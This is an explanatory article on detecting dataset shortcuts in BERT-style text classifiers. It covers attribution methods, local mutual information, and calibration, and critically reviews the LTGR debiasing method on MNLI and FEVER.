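# Finding dataset shortcuts in transformer text classifiers with attribution methods

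## Shortcuts, attribution scores, word-label statistics and calibration

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review or "toxic" to a comment. Developers train it on thousands of labelled examples and then measure its accuracy on others that they held back. A classifier can do well on this test by relying on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in a dataset but do not determine it. For example, if most reviews that mention a certain actor happen to be favourable, training leads the model to rely on the actor's name, which fails when the data change. "Awful", by contrast, is a genuine word for this task because its meaning bears on whether the review is negative.

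Methods for finding shortcuts mostly use two measurements. Attribution scores estimate how much each word contributed to a model's prediction, and word-label statistics show which words occur with which labels in the training data. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is also relevant because a shortcut can make a model confident in a wrong prediction.

### Annotation artifacts

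Some of the best-known shortcuts in text come from natural language inference. The task is to decide whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral"). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the two large datasets for this task, SNLI (2015) and MultiNLI (2018). Each worker received a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one per label.

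Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) showed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that this procedure left traces of the label in the hypothesis itself. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone, without the premises needed to infer the label. It classified 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for guessing.

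The workers' habits probably account for this. Negation is a quick way to write a contradiction. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." As a result, words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction. For entailments the workers generalised, replacing a dog with an "animal" or a beach with "outdoors", and for neutral hypotheses they added an adjective or a purpose that the premise did not mention. "Cat" was associated with contradiction in SNLI, most likely because so many of the photographs behind the premises showed dogs. Length was also related to the label, as half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least twelve tokens were neutral. Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artifacts and trace a few of them to the sample answer in the workers' instructions,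 which contained both "animals" and "outdoors".

The individual examples can still be correct. The sentence about the sticks, for instance, does contradict its premise. The problem is in the distribution, where "no" appears with one label far more often than with the others. Deleting examples is an awkward fix, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word associated with only the other two labels.

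The 67% figure shows that a shortcut was available, but not that the serious inference systems of the time used it. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into Easy examples, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and Hard examples, which it had not. The best of the three systems they tested scored 93.4% on Easy and 72.7% on Hard examples in SNLI, and 87.6% and 64.1% on the MultiNLI test set that matched the training genres. They concluded that the systems relied heavily on artifacts. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Hard examples may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to artifacts, and the split cannot separate the two causes.

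### Why a held-out test set does not reveal a shortcut

Shortcuts also occur outside language. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give a toy example with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network trained on them classifies new pictures of the same kind very well, but its accuracy drops to chance when the shapes appear in other positions, because it had learned location. At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller), and the pictures don't show which rule was intended.

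The usual test set does not reveal shortcuts either. Developers commonly make one by randomly splitting a single collection, so patterns in the training part also hold in the test part, apart from sampling noise. If "no" accompanies contradiction in 80% of the training hypotheses that contain it, it will do so in about 80% of such test hypotheses too, and a model that has learned "no means contradiction" will look about as good on the test set as it did in training. Developers can use a held-out set to detect a model that has merely memorised its examples, but to detect a shortcut they need out-of-distribution data, which is test data where the patterns of the training set no longer hold. To build it, they usually need some idea of which pattern to break.

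Overall accuracy can hide the effect of a shortcut even when the test set includes examples where the shortcut fails. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, used a language model to rewrite sentences from film reviews, mostly putting positive ones in Gen Z slang and negative ones in mock-Shakespearean English. With a 90/10 association between style and label, a BERT classifier had an overall accuracy of about 90%, but its accuracy was about 27% on the worst of the four combinations of label and style.

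### How an encoder classifier turns words into probabilities

An encoder classifier reads the whole text at once and outputs a probability for each label. The standard example is BERT, a pretrained model from Google. Most experiments on textual shortcuts use BERT or a closely related model, and according to Kasa and colleagues, such encoders still dominate text classification in 2026.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one, a vector of 768 numbers in BERT's basic version. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In each layer every token's vector takes in information from the others, so that the vector for "good" can come to reflect the "not" in front of it. A special marker token stands at the start of every text, and its vector after the last layer, $h$, serves as a summary of the whole. Multiplying $h$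 by a matrix of learned weights (the "head") gives one number per label. These numbers are the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

With two labels and logits of 2 for positive and 0 for negative, the model gives "positive" a probability of about 88%. The model predicts the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

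Training adjusts all the weights to raise the probability of the correct label on the training examples. This objective does not distinguish "awful" from an actor's name, so the model can learn to use either one if it lowers the error.

### Attribution scores

An attribution score measures how much one input word contributed to a model's prediction. Several methods compute these scores, and they define "contributed" differently. Below, $f_c$ is the model's output for label $c$ (its logit or probability), and $x_i$ is the embedding of word $i$.

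Gradient norm measures how strongly the output would respond to a small change in a word's embedding. The score is the length of the gradient $\nabla_{x_i} f_c$, which has one entry for each dimension of the embedding. The idea came from computer vision, where *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) ranks the pixels of an image this way, on the reasoning that near any given image a complicated network behaves roughly like a linear function with the gradient as its weights. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) applies the same approximation to word embeddings. Because a length is never negative, the score doesn't distinguish words that support the label from words that count against it.

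Gradient times input takes the dot product of the gradient with the embedding, $\nabla_{x_i} f_c \cdot x_i$, which gives a signed score. For a linear model, this score equals the weight times the input value, which is exactly what that input added to the output. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, describe gradient times input as measuring saliency and gradient norm as measuring sensitivity. A model may be very sensitive to changes at one position even if the word there contributed little to the output.

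Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, deals with a failure of plain gradients. Take a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient method gives $x$ no credit, although $x$ is the only reason the output is 1. Classifiers flatten out in a similar way when they are very sure. The remedy is to start from a reference input $x'$ that stands for "no information" and average the gradients along the straight line from there to the real input:

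$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha$$

$F$ is the model's output, $j$ runs over the individual numbers in the embeddings, and a word's score is the sum of its values. In the flat example, the average slope between 0 and 2 is one half and the distance is 2, so $x$ gets its full credit of 1. In general, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Software approximates the integral with a finite sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, and they advise checking that the scores add up to approximately $F(x) - F(x')$. There is less agreement on which reference input to use. They recommend all-zero embeddings for text, arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, while other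 researchers use a text filled with BERT's mask token.

LIME needs no access to the model's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate many copies of a text with random subsets of its words deleted, run the classifier on each copy, and fit a small linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. The linear model's weights are the attribution scores, and a cap on the number of words keeps the explanation short. The explanation describes the classifier only near that one text. If the classifier is strongly non-linear even there, a linear model may describe it badly, though Ribeiro and colleagues point out that one can measure the quality of the fit.

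Attention weights are the proportions in which a transformer layer mixes information from different tokens. They are a convenient substitute for attribution scores because the model computes them anyway, but their reliability is disputed. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared them with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out, and often found little correlation. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights inside trained classifiers and concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year that such results do not rule attention out as an explanation in every case. Much of this dispute concerned older recurrent networks with a single attention layer, so it applies only loosely to BERT. An objection from Bastings and Filippova applies fully to BERT. By the time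 a later layer attends to a token, that token's vector already contains information from its neighbours, so the weight cannot be attributed to that word alone.

These methods can give the same token very different scores. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares four of them on one BERT prediction for a film review that contained the name "eastwood". Gradient norm gave the name the highest score of any token, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a score in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model was relying on actors' names could not have used this comparison to check.

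That developer needs a faithful explanation, meaning one that reflects what the model used, whether or not it looks sensible to people. A method that always highlighted "awful" and "awesome" would please most readers but would be useless for finding a model that relies on "eastwood". Researchers can compare the faithfulness of different methods by planting shortcuts, which are cues they insert into the training data so that they know what the model relies on. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that even faithful scores are limited, because they give each word a weight but do not show how the words interact or what rule the model applied to them.

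### Local mutual information

The dataset side of the comparison is simpler, since it requires only counting. The usual measure is local mutual information (LMI), which Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, took over from earlier work on corpora and applied to shortcuts in BERT. For a word $w$ and a label $y$,

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w, y) = p(w, y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

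The logarithm measures how strongly the word is associated with the label. It is zero if the label is equally common with and without the word, and negative if the label is less common with the word. The factor in front, $p(w,y)$, is the share of all word tokens in the dataset that are this word in a text with this label. It gives more weight to frequent words.

A made-up set of film reviews has 10,000 word tokens, half of them in positive reviews, so $p(\text{positive}) = 0.5$. The following values for three of its tokens and the positive label use natural logarithms.

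| Token | Occurrences | In positive reviews | $p(y \mid w)$ | Log ratio | LMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "!" | 500 | 350 | 0.70 | 0.336 | 0.0118 |
| "awesome" | 60 | 57 | 0.95 | 0.642 | 0.0037 |
| "Spielberg" | 20 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.642 | 0.0012 |

For the exclamation mark, $p(w,y)$ is 350/10,000, or 0.035, and multiplying by $\log(0.70/0.5)$ gives 0.0118. It would rank last of the three by the log ratio alone, but LMI ranks it first, at more than three times the value for "awesome", because it is a weak but very common cue. This weighting suits the search for shortcuts because a model in training gains more from a weak cue in hundreds of reviews than from a strong one in twenty reviews. However, a rare shortcut, such as a director's name, can rank far down the list.

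The log ratio without the frequency factor is called pointwise mutual information. Gururangan and colleagues used it to find their artifacts, first adding 100 to every count to keep rare words from dominating the top of the ranking. In the made-up reviews, this method would also rank the exclamation mark first, with an adjusted positive share of 64%, compared with 60% for "awesome" and 54% for "Spielberg".

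Ranking every word in a dataset by its LMI for a given label produces a distribution with a short head and a very long tail. Du and colleagues define the head, called the "LMI head" here, as the top 5% of words. In the datasets they examined, it held mostly function words, negations, punctuation and numbers, which carry little of the information the task requires. The more informative words were in the tail.

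The divisor in $p(w,y)$ has to be the total number of tokens, as in the example above, for $p(w,y)$ to be a probability. Du and colleagues instead describe it as the number of unique words in the training set. Changing the divisor multiplies every LMI value by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking, provided that $p(y)$ is still a true share.

### Calibration and temperature scaling

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes at 80% confidence are right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the large networks of the time were mostly overconfident, even though they were more accurate than earlier networks.

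The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the predictions into $M$ groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of predictions. Suppose that a sentiment classifier makes 100 predictions at 95% confidence, of which 85 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gap is 0.10 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half of the predictions, so the ECE is 0.05. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, values between 0.04 and 0.10 were typical before any correction.

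A model can have a low ECE and still be useless or rely on a shortcut. On a balanced two-label test set, a model that assigns 50% probability to each label for every input has an ECE of about zero but cannot distinguish the labels. A model that relies entirely on a shortcut that holds in 90% of cases, and reports 90% confidence each time, is perfectly calibrated as long as the shortcut keeps holding at that rate.

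Temperature scaling, the standard fix for overconfidence, divides every logit by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a $T$ below 1 spreads them apart. Developers choose the $T$ that maximizes the likelihood of the correct labels on a held-out set and leave the rest of the model unchanged. This division does not change which logit is largest, so the predicted labels and the accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property. They also note that the widely used software library scikit-learn now includes the method.

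Fitting $T$ to the 200 predictions above gives about 1.66. The 95% predictions drop to roughly 85.5%, which is close to their actual accuracy. The 60% predictions also drop, to about 56%, which makes their calibration worse. Overall, the ECE falls from 0.05 to about 0.02. A single $T$ cannot correct every bin separately, but in practice it reduces the error substantially. For a recurrent network trained on film-review sentiment, Guo and colleagues saw the ECE fall from 6.63% to 1.84%.

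Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out set used to fit the temperature comes from the same distribution as the data the model will later run on. If a shortcut works in the held-out set, the temperature is therefore fitted as if the shortcut will keep working. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites an earlier large comparison in which calibration and accuracy both worsened when the distribution shifted. The fit also fails if the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out set, because the likelihood then keeps improving as $T$ approaches zero, which drives every confidence towards 100%. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding values of $T$ below 1 as a simple safeguard.

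### Why neither statistics nor attributions suffice alone

An example from Ribeiro and colleagues shows what each kind of evidence contributes. They trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. LIME showed that, for one message, the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

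The count alone would have shown that the shortcut was available, but not that this classifier used it, since a model may ignore a cue that other words make redundant. The LIME scores suggest that the classifier did use the word, but they are only one method's estimate, and the disagreement over "eastwood" shows that such an estimate may be unreliable. A word that scores high on both measurements is more likely to be a shortcut the classifier uses than a word that scores high on only one. This is the reasoning behind Du and colleagues' rule, which looks for words with top attribution scores that also lie in the LMI head.

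Even when a word's attribution score and log ratio agree, the word may not be genuine evidence for the label. In the made-up reviews, "awesome" and "Spielberg" have the same log ratio, and both could easily get high attribution scores. A person can tell them apart because only "awesome" expresses praise, just as Ribeiro and colleagues knew that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. Some words are hard to judge even this way. *The Reliability Paradox* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024) discusses "President" and "Minister" in a dataset of news articles, where both words are typical of the "World" category. They are fair evidence that a story concerns world affairs, but models relied on them so heavily that they misclassified articles from other categories that mentioned one of them.

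## Matching attribution scores to word-label statistics

In 2021 Du and colleagues applied their rule to MultiNLI (MNLI), which has 392,702 training pairs, and to FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with 242,911 training examples. In FEVER, a model reads a claim and a passage of evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is not enough to tell.

Annotators wrote the FEVER claims, and some of their wording predicts the label, much as it does in the MNLI hypotheses. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT, trained on the claims without any evidence, classified 61.7% of them correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Of the training claims containing "did not", 83% had the "refutes" label, although only about a fifth of all training claims did. Both datasets therefore contained shortcuts, and the rule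 was meant to test whether trained models used them.

### The rule

The procedure has four steps.

1. For each label, rank the words in the training set by LMI and take the LMI head (the top 5%).
2. Train the classifier, then compute integrated gradients for every training example, using an all-zero reference input, 50 steps, and the probability of the correct label as the output.
3. Reduce each word's attribution vector to a single number, its length, and rank the words in the example by this number.
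4. Flag the example if either of its two top-ranked words is in the LMI head.

Some of these choices affect what a flag means. As with gradient norm, a word that counts against the correct label can rank as high as a word that supports it. Du and colleagues chose the 5% cutoff by judgement, because it seemed to capture most of the shortcut words. They do not specify which label's head an example's words have to match. Bihani and Rayz, who later reused the rule to study calibration, chose the head of the predicted label and checked the top three words.

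The wrong divisor in the printed LMI formula, described above, does not affect the flags, but it can give probabilities above 1. With 50,000 distinct words, a word that occurred 100,000 times with one label would get a probability of 2. Schuster and colleagues, whom Du and colleagues cite for the formula, divide by the total number of occurrences.

### The missing chance rate

The table shows the share of training examples in which at least one of the top-ranked words was in the LMI head. The last two columns are illustrative calculations, explained below.

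| Words checked | MNLI | FEVER | Random picks, 30% of words in head | Random picks, 12% of words in head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 25.3% | 10.8% | 30% | 12% |
| Top 2 | 51.3% | 26.9% | 51% | 23% |
| Top 3 | 66.0% | 31.4% | 66% | 32% |

Du and colleagues took the first two columns as evidence that the models rely too heavily on words with high LMI. That would follow if a 5% head could be expected to match about 5% of the time, but the head is 5% of the *distinct* words. LMI favours common words, so the head makes up a much larger share of running text. In *DBR*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) computed LMI over the most highly attributed words in MNLI, and the highest value they list for entailment is for "the", followed by "and".

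Suppose that 30% of the words in an example were in the head. The chance of picking at least one head word at random would be 30% with one pick, 51% with two ($1 - 0.7^2$) and 66% with three ($1 - 0.7^3$). Those figures are very close to the MNLI results, and a share of 12% would come close to the FEVER results. Du and colleagues do not report the true shares, so the match rates could be above chance, at chance or slightly below it.

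The missing figure would be easy to compute. One could count the share of each example's words that are in the head, or repeatedly draw random words from the example, and compare the result with the observed match rate. The random words should come mainly from the hypothesis or claim, where most of the top-ranked words were, because those sentences may have a different share of head words than the premises and evidence.

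In the published rates, the second-ranked word was in the head more often than the top-ranked word. In MNLI, the top-ranked word was in the head in 25.3% of examples. Including the second word raised the match rate by 26.0 points, so the second word was in the head in at least 26.0% of examples. In FEVER, the top-ranked word matched in 10.8% of examples and the second in at least 16.1%. If the model strongly preferred head words, the top-ranked word should be in the head more often than the second. The rates are therefore evidence against a strong preference for head words over the rest of the text, but they don't rule out a weaker one.

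A model can also have a legitimate reason to focus on a matching word. In one MNLI example from Du and colleagues, the premise is about increasing national saving to 19 and the hypothesis is "national savings are 18 now". The model wrongly predicted entailment, with 67% confidence, and they attribute the error to the "shortcut number 18". But the two sentences conflict at 18, so a careful reader would focus on it too. In another example, the premise describes a record that provided important context, and the hypothesis is that the record "gave no context". The word "no" is a well-known artifact of the dataset, but it also makes this hypothesis a contradiction. The rule flags both a model that used "no" correctly and one that would answer "contradiction" to any sentence containing it.

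### Which sentence the top words came from

The top-ranked word was also usually in the hypothesis or claim, which is harder to explain by chance. In MNLI, it was in the hypothesis in 75.8% of entailment examples, 94.6% of contradictions and 96.3% of neutral examples. In FEVER, it was in the claim for 99.4% of supported claims, 99.9% of refuted claims and 83.8% of those without enough evidence. Hypotheses and claims tend to be shorter than their premises and evidence, so random picks would have fallen there less than half of the time.

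Du and colleagues concluded that the models attend to only one of the two sentences, but their accuracy figures do not fit this conclusion. A model trained on FEVER claims alone reached 67.2%, while the model that was also given the evidence reached 85.1%. The full model must therefore have used the evidence for many of its answers, even though its top-ranked word was almost always in the claim.

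The way they computed the attributions probably explains the mismatch. Their classifier consisted of BERT, a bidirectional LSTM (an older kind of network that reads a sequence in both directions), a pooling step and two further layers. They applied integrated gradients only to the part after BERT, treating BERT's output vectors as the input. By then each vector contains information from the rest of the text, including the other sentence. A high score at the position of "only" therefore means that the vector there mattered to the later layers, but not necessarily that the word did, since the information those layers used may have come from the evidence.

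How much this matters depends on how thoroughly BERT mixes its inputs. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributed to each of BERT's internal vectors. They found strong mixing, with a word's contribution to the vector at its own position shrinking from layer to layer, although it usually remained the largest. The score at a position is therefore some evidence about the word there, but the other words combined may have contributed more to that vector.

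A result from Li and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They took BERT's vectors for the three most highly attributed words in each MNLI example and trained a very small network to predict the label from those vectors alone. It was right 97.25% of the time on examples it had not seen. In the hypothesis-only experiments described above, a simple classifier that used every word of the hypothesis was right about 54% of the time. Three isolated words can hardly carry that much information about the label. Either their vectors contained information from the rest of the text, or the choice of words revealed the label, because the attributions were for the correct label and came from a model that had already trained on the same examples. Li and colleagues, however, interpret the figure as a sign of how strong the shortcuts are.

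The reference input adds a further uncertainty. An all-zero vector at this stage is one that BERT would not normally produce, and it does not represent an empty text. In later tests with planted shortcuts, a zero reference was a weak choice even at the level of the word embeddings. Scoring the words themselves would require carrying the gradients back through BERT to those embeddings, which takes more computation.

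### Early learning and the shortcut degree

The second signal is based on how the model changes during training. Du and colleagues expected models to learn shortcuts first, because a simple cue that covers many examples reduces the training error fastest. They saved a copy of the model after the first of six epochs (passes through the training data) and compared it with the final model. If the two models predicted different labels for an example, its early-learning score $v$ was zero. If they agreed, $v$ was the cosine similarity between their lists of attribution scores, which is close to 1 when both models distributed importance over the words in similar proportions.

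The **shortcut degree** $b$ of an example is the sum of the flag $u$ (1 for a match with the LMI head, 0 otherwise) and the similarity $v$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If rescaling means halving, an example with a similarity of 0.8 gets a degree of 0.9 with a match and 0.4 without one.

The weakness of $v$ is that models also learn things other than shortcuts early. A model may correctly label a pair of sentences with an obvious relationship after one epoch, and the same words may remain important until the end of training. Du and colleagues also froze BERT's weights during the first epoch, so the early copy is a new classification head on top of a BERT that has not yet adapted to the task. The similarity between the two copies therefore depends partly on how much BERT changed afterwards.

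To test whether models learn shortcuts first, Du and colleagues split the MNLI training set into halves by shortcut degree. They trained on one half after the other and measured validation accuracy ten times during the first epoch. When the high-degree half came first, accuracy rose over the first five measurements. When training switched to the low-degree half, accuracy fell and validation loss increased.

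They took this to confirm that the degree identifies shortcut examples and that models learn these first. However, the experiment is partly circular because early learning is one of the two components of the degree. Every example whose predicted label changed after the first epoch has a $v$ of zero, which pushes it towards the low-degree half. That half will contain many of the ambiguous and mislabelled examples, and training on a long run of them could lower accuracy whether or not shortcuts were involved. The validation set also has the same word-label patterns as the training set, so good accuracy on it could come from shortcuts or from learning the task. Splitting the data by the LMI match alone and testing on out-of-distribution data would have avoided both problems.

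### LTGR

Du and colleagues used the shortcut degree to train a model that relies less on shortcuts. Their method, LTGR (for "long-tailed distribution guided regularizer"), makes the training targets less certain for examples that contain a strong shortcut, because models are often overconfident on those examples.

A first model, the teacher, trains in the ordinary way and outputs a probability $p_j$ for each label $j$ on every training example. LTGR then softens these probabilities according to the example's shortcut degree:

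$$s_j = \frac{p_j^{\,1-b}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,1-b}}$$

A degree of 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a degree of 1 makes all labels equally likely. For a teacher output of (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) and a degree of 0.5, the formula takes the square root of each number, giving (0.949, 0.265, 0.173), and divides by their sum, 1.386, to get about (0.68, 0.19, 0.12). Dividing the teacher's logits by a temperature of $1/(1-b)$, which is 2 in this example, gives the same result, so LTGR in effect gives each training example its own temperature.

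A second model with the same architecture, the student, then trains on targets that combine 80% softened probabilities with 20% correct label. If the first label is correct in the example above, the student's target is about (0.75, 0.15, 0.10). An example with the maximum degree of 1 has a target of about (0.47, 0.27, 0.27), which still favours the correct label but trains the student to be much less confident. The teacher is not needed after training.

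The softening formula comes from *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020), where the exponent depends on a deliberately weak model that sees only a known shortcut, such as word overlap between premise and hypothesis. The more confidently this model predicts the correct label, the more the method softens the target. Researchers therefore have to know the shortcut in advance. LTGR's main attraction is that it removes this requirement by replacing the weak model with the shortcut degree.

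### What the randomly assigned control shows

Du and colleagues tested LTGR on two out-of-distribution sets for MNLI. MNLI-hard contains the Hard examples described earlier, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. HANS contains 30,000 artificial sentence pairs that test whether a model relies on overlapping words. One pair has the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". A model that answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap scores 50% on HANS.

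They also trained variants with only one of the two signals, and a control in which they shuffled the shortcut degrees among the training examples. The control softens targets by the same amounts overall, but applies those amounts to the wrong examples. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

| Training | MNLI | MNLI-hard | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.20 | 75.38 | 52.17 |
| Randomly assigned degrees | 84.18 | 73.66 | 55.28 |
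| LMI match only | 84.28 | 76.56 | 57.12 |
| Early learning only | 84.35 | 76.51 | 56.39 |
| Both signals (LTGR) | 84.39 | 77.12 | 58.03 |

LTGR improved HANS accuracy by 5.86 points, but the control improved it by 3.11, so about half of the gain did not depend on softening the right examples. Training on a teacher's softened outputs seems to help on HANS by itself. Utama and colleagues found something similar a year earlier. Their full method raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 69.1%, and just training a student on the teacher's unsoftened outputs raised it to 64.4%.

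On MNLI-hard, the control scored 1.72 points below ordinary training, while LTGR scored 1.74 points above it, so here it clearly mattered which examples had the softer targets. This is the best evidence that the shortcut degree measures something relevant. MNLI-hard is also a more suitable test than HANS, because it targets cues in the hypothesis, while HANS mainly tests word overlap and syntax. The result still doesn't show that the degree measures *shortcuts*, because a score that reflected only how easy an example is might do as well, and Du and colleagues did not test one.

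HANS scores also vary widely between training runs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On one of the six parts of HANS, where the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise but does not follow from it, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. A 50-point difference in one part changes the overall score by about 8 points, more than LTGR's whole gain. Du and colleagues averaged three runs and did not report the spread, so random variation between runs could account for some of the 2.75-point difference between LTGR and the control.

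The baseline was also unusually low. Utama and colleagues report that ordinary BERT, without the LSTM, scored 61.1% on HANS. Li and colleagues report 62.4% on HANS and 77.0% on MNLI-hard. LTGR scored lower than ordinary BERT on HANS, at 58.03%, and about the same on MNLI-hard, at 77.12%. Du and colleagues noticed the difference on HANS and suggested that the LSTM, which they had added to make the attributions easier to compute, may have made the shortcut problem worse. If so, LTGR may have done little more than offset the LSTM's effect.

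The FEVER results are similar in size, but Du and colleagues report no random control for them. They tested on two "symmetric" sets that extend the work of Schuster and colleagues, who wrote a second claim-evidence pair for each original pair, with the same relationship but contrary facts. For example, "Tim Roth is an English actor" got the counterpart "Tim Roth is an American actor". Pairing each claim with the other's evidence gives two more examples with the opposite label. Every claim then appears once with each label, so the label can't be predicted from the claim's wording alone. LTGR raised accuracy from 54.01% to 57.88% on the first set and from 62.40% to 65.03% on the second, with no loss on the ordinary FEVER test.

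Unlike some alternatives, LTGR keeps its accuracy on the ordinary test. In the same experiments, product-of-experts, which trains a model to correct the errors of a deliberately biased one, scored 58.57% on HANS, slightly better than LTGR, but lost two points on MNLI.

### The planted quotation mark

In a final test, Du and colleagues added an artificial shortcut to MNLI. They put a double quotation mark in front of the hypothesis in 10% of the entailment examples, or about 13,000 examples, and trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. When they then added the mark to every example in MNLI-hard, the model always predicted "entailment", so its accuracy was 100% on entailment examples and zero on the other two classes. On ordinary MNLI examples without the mark, its accuracy was 81.96%, which is close to normal, so the usual test would not have revealed the shortcut.

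In the examples Du and colleagues show, the mark had the highest attribution score. It was also in the LMI head for entailment, with a much higher LMI than the natural shortcuts. Both parts of the rule therefore worked on a cue that the model was known to use. But Du and colleagues do not report how many of the 13,000 marked examples the rule flagged, so it is unclear how often the rule detects a shortcut that is certainly there. An almost perfect cue is also much easier to detect than the natural ones, most of which occur with every label.

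LTGR reduced the model's dependence on the mark but did not eliminate that dependence. With the mark present, accuracy rose from zero to 30.45% on contradictions and to 17.53% on neutral examples, so the model still got most of them wrong.

### Later changes to the method

Later researchers changed how they used both the attribution scores and the word-label statistics. Li and colleagues, whose team included Du, stopped using the LMI match to select words. Their 2025 method masks the three words with the highest attribution scores in a training example and trains the model to give similar predictions with and without them. They acknowledge that some of these words will be genuine evidence for the label, such as "excellent" in a film review. To limit the harm from masking genuine words, they mask more often in examples where the small network described above is very confident. HANS accuracy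 rose from 62.4% to 68.6% and MNLI-hard accuracy from 77.0% to 78.8%, this time from a normal BERT baseline. They did not test masking random words instead, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the attributions.

Another variant spared words that ranked in the top ten for both entailment and contradiction, since these are poor predictors of the label. HANS accuracy rose by 0.3 points to 68.9%, but HANS scores vary too much for a gain this small to show that sparing those words helped.

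*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) replaces both the 5% cutoff and the attribution scores. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as short code that returns true or false for any text. The system then tests whether each pattern occurs with some label more often than expected by chance, a comparison that the LMI head lacks. It corrects for the number of patterns tested and repeats the test on a separate part of the data.

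To test whether a classifier uses a pattern, the system first checks whether the classifier predicts the pattern's associated label unusually often on examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. If it does, one language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping their meaning, and a second checks the result. The system counts the pattern as a shortcut the classifier uses if the probability of the associated label falls significantly after the edit.

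On MNLI, nine of ten patterns passed this test for BERT and six passed for RoBERTa, a related encoder classifier. BERT depended on several cues for contradiction that RoBERTa did not. Word-label statistics could not have revealed this difference, because both models were trained on the same data. No pattern passed on film-review sentiment.

Removing the negation from a contradiction while keeping it a contradiction usually means rewriting part of the sentence, and those other changes may also affect the prediction. Still, an edit directly tests whether the prediction depends on the cue, whereas a high attribution score for a word near the top of the LMI ranking only suggests that it might.

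## Separating spurious words from genuine ones by comparing datasets

The LMI-head rule cannot tell a genuine word from a shortcut, because "awful" and "Spielberg" can both have a high attribution score and a high LMI. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two kinds of word using a second dataset for the same task. "Awful" should matter to a sentiment classifier whether the review is about a film, a restaurant or a toaster, while "Spielberg" should matter only for films.

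### From attention to a list of shortcuts

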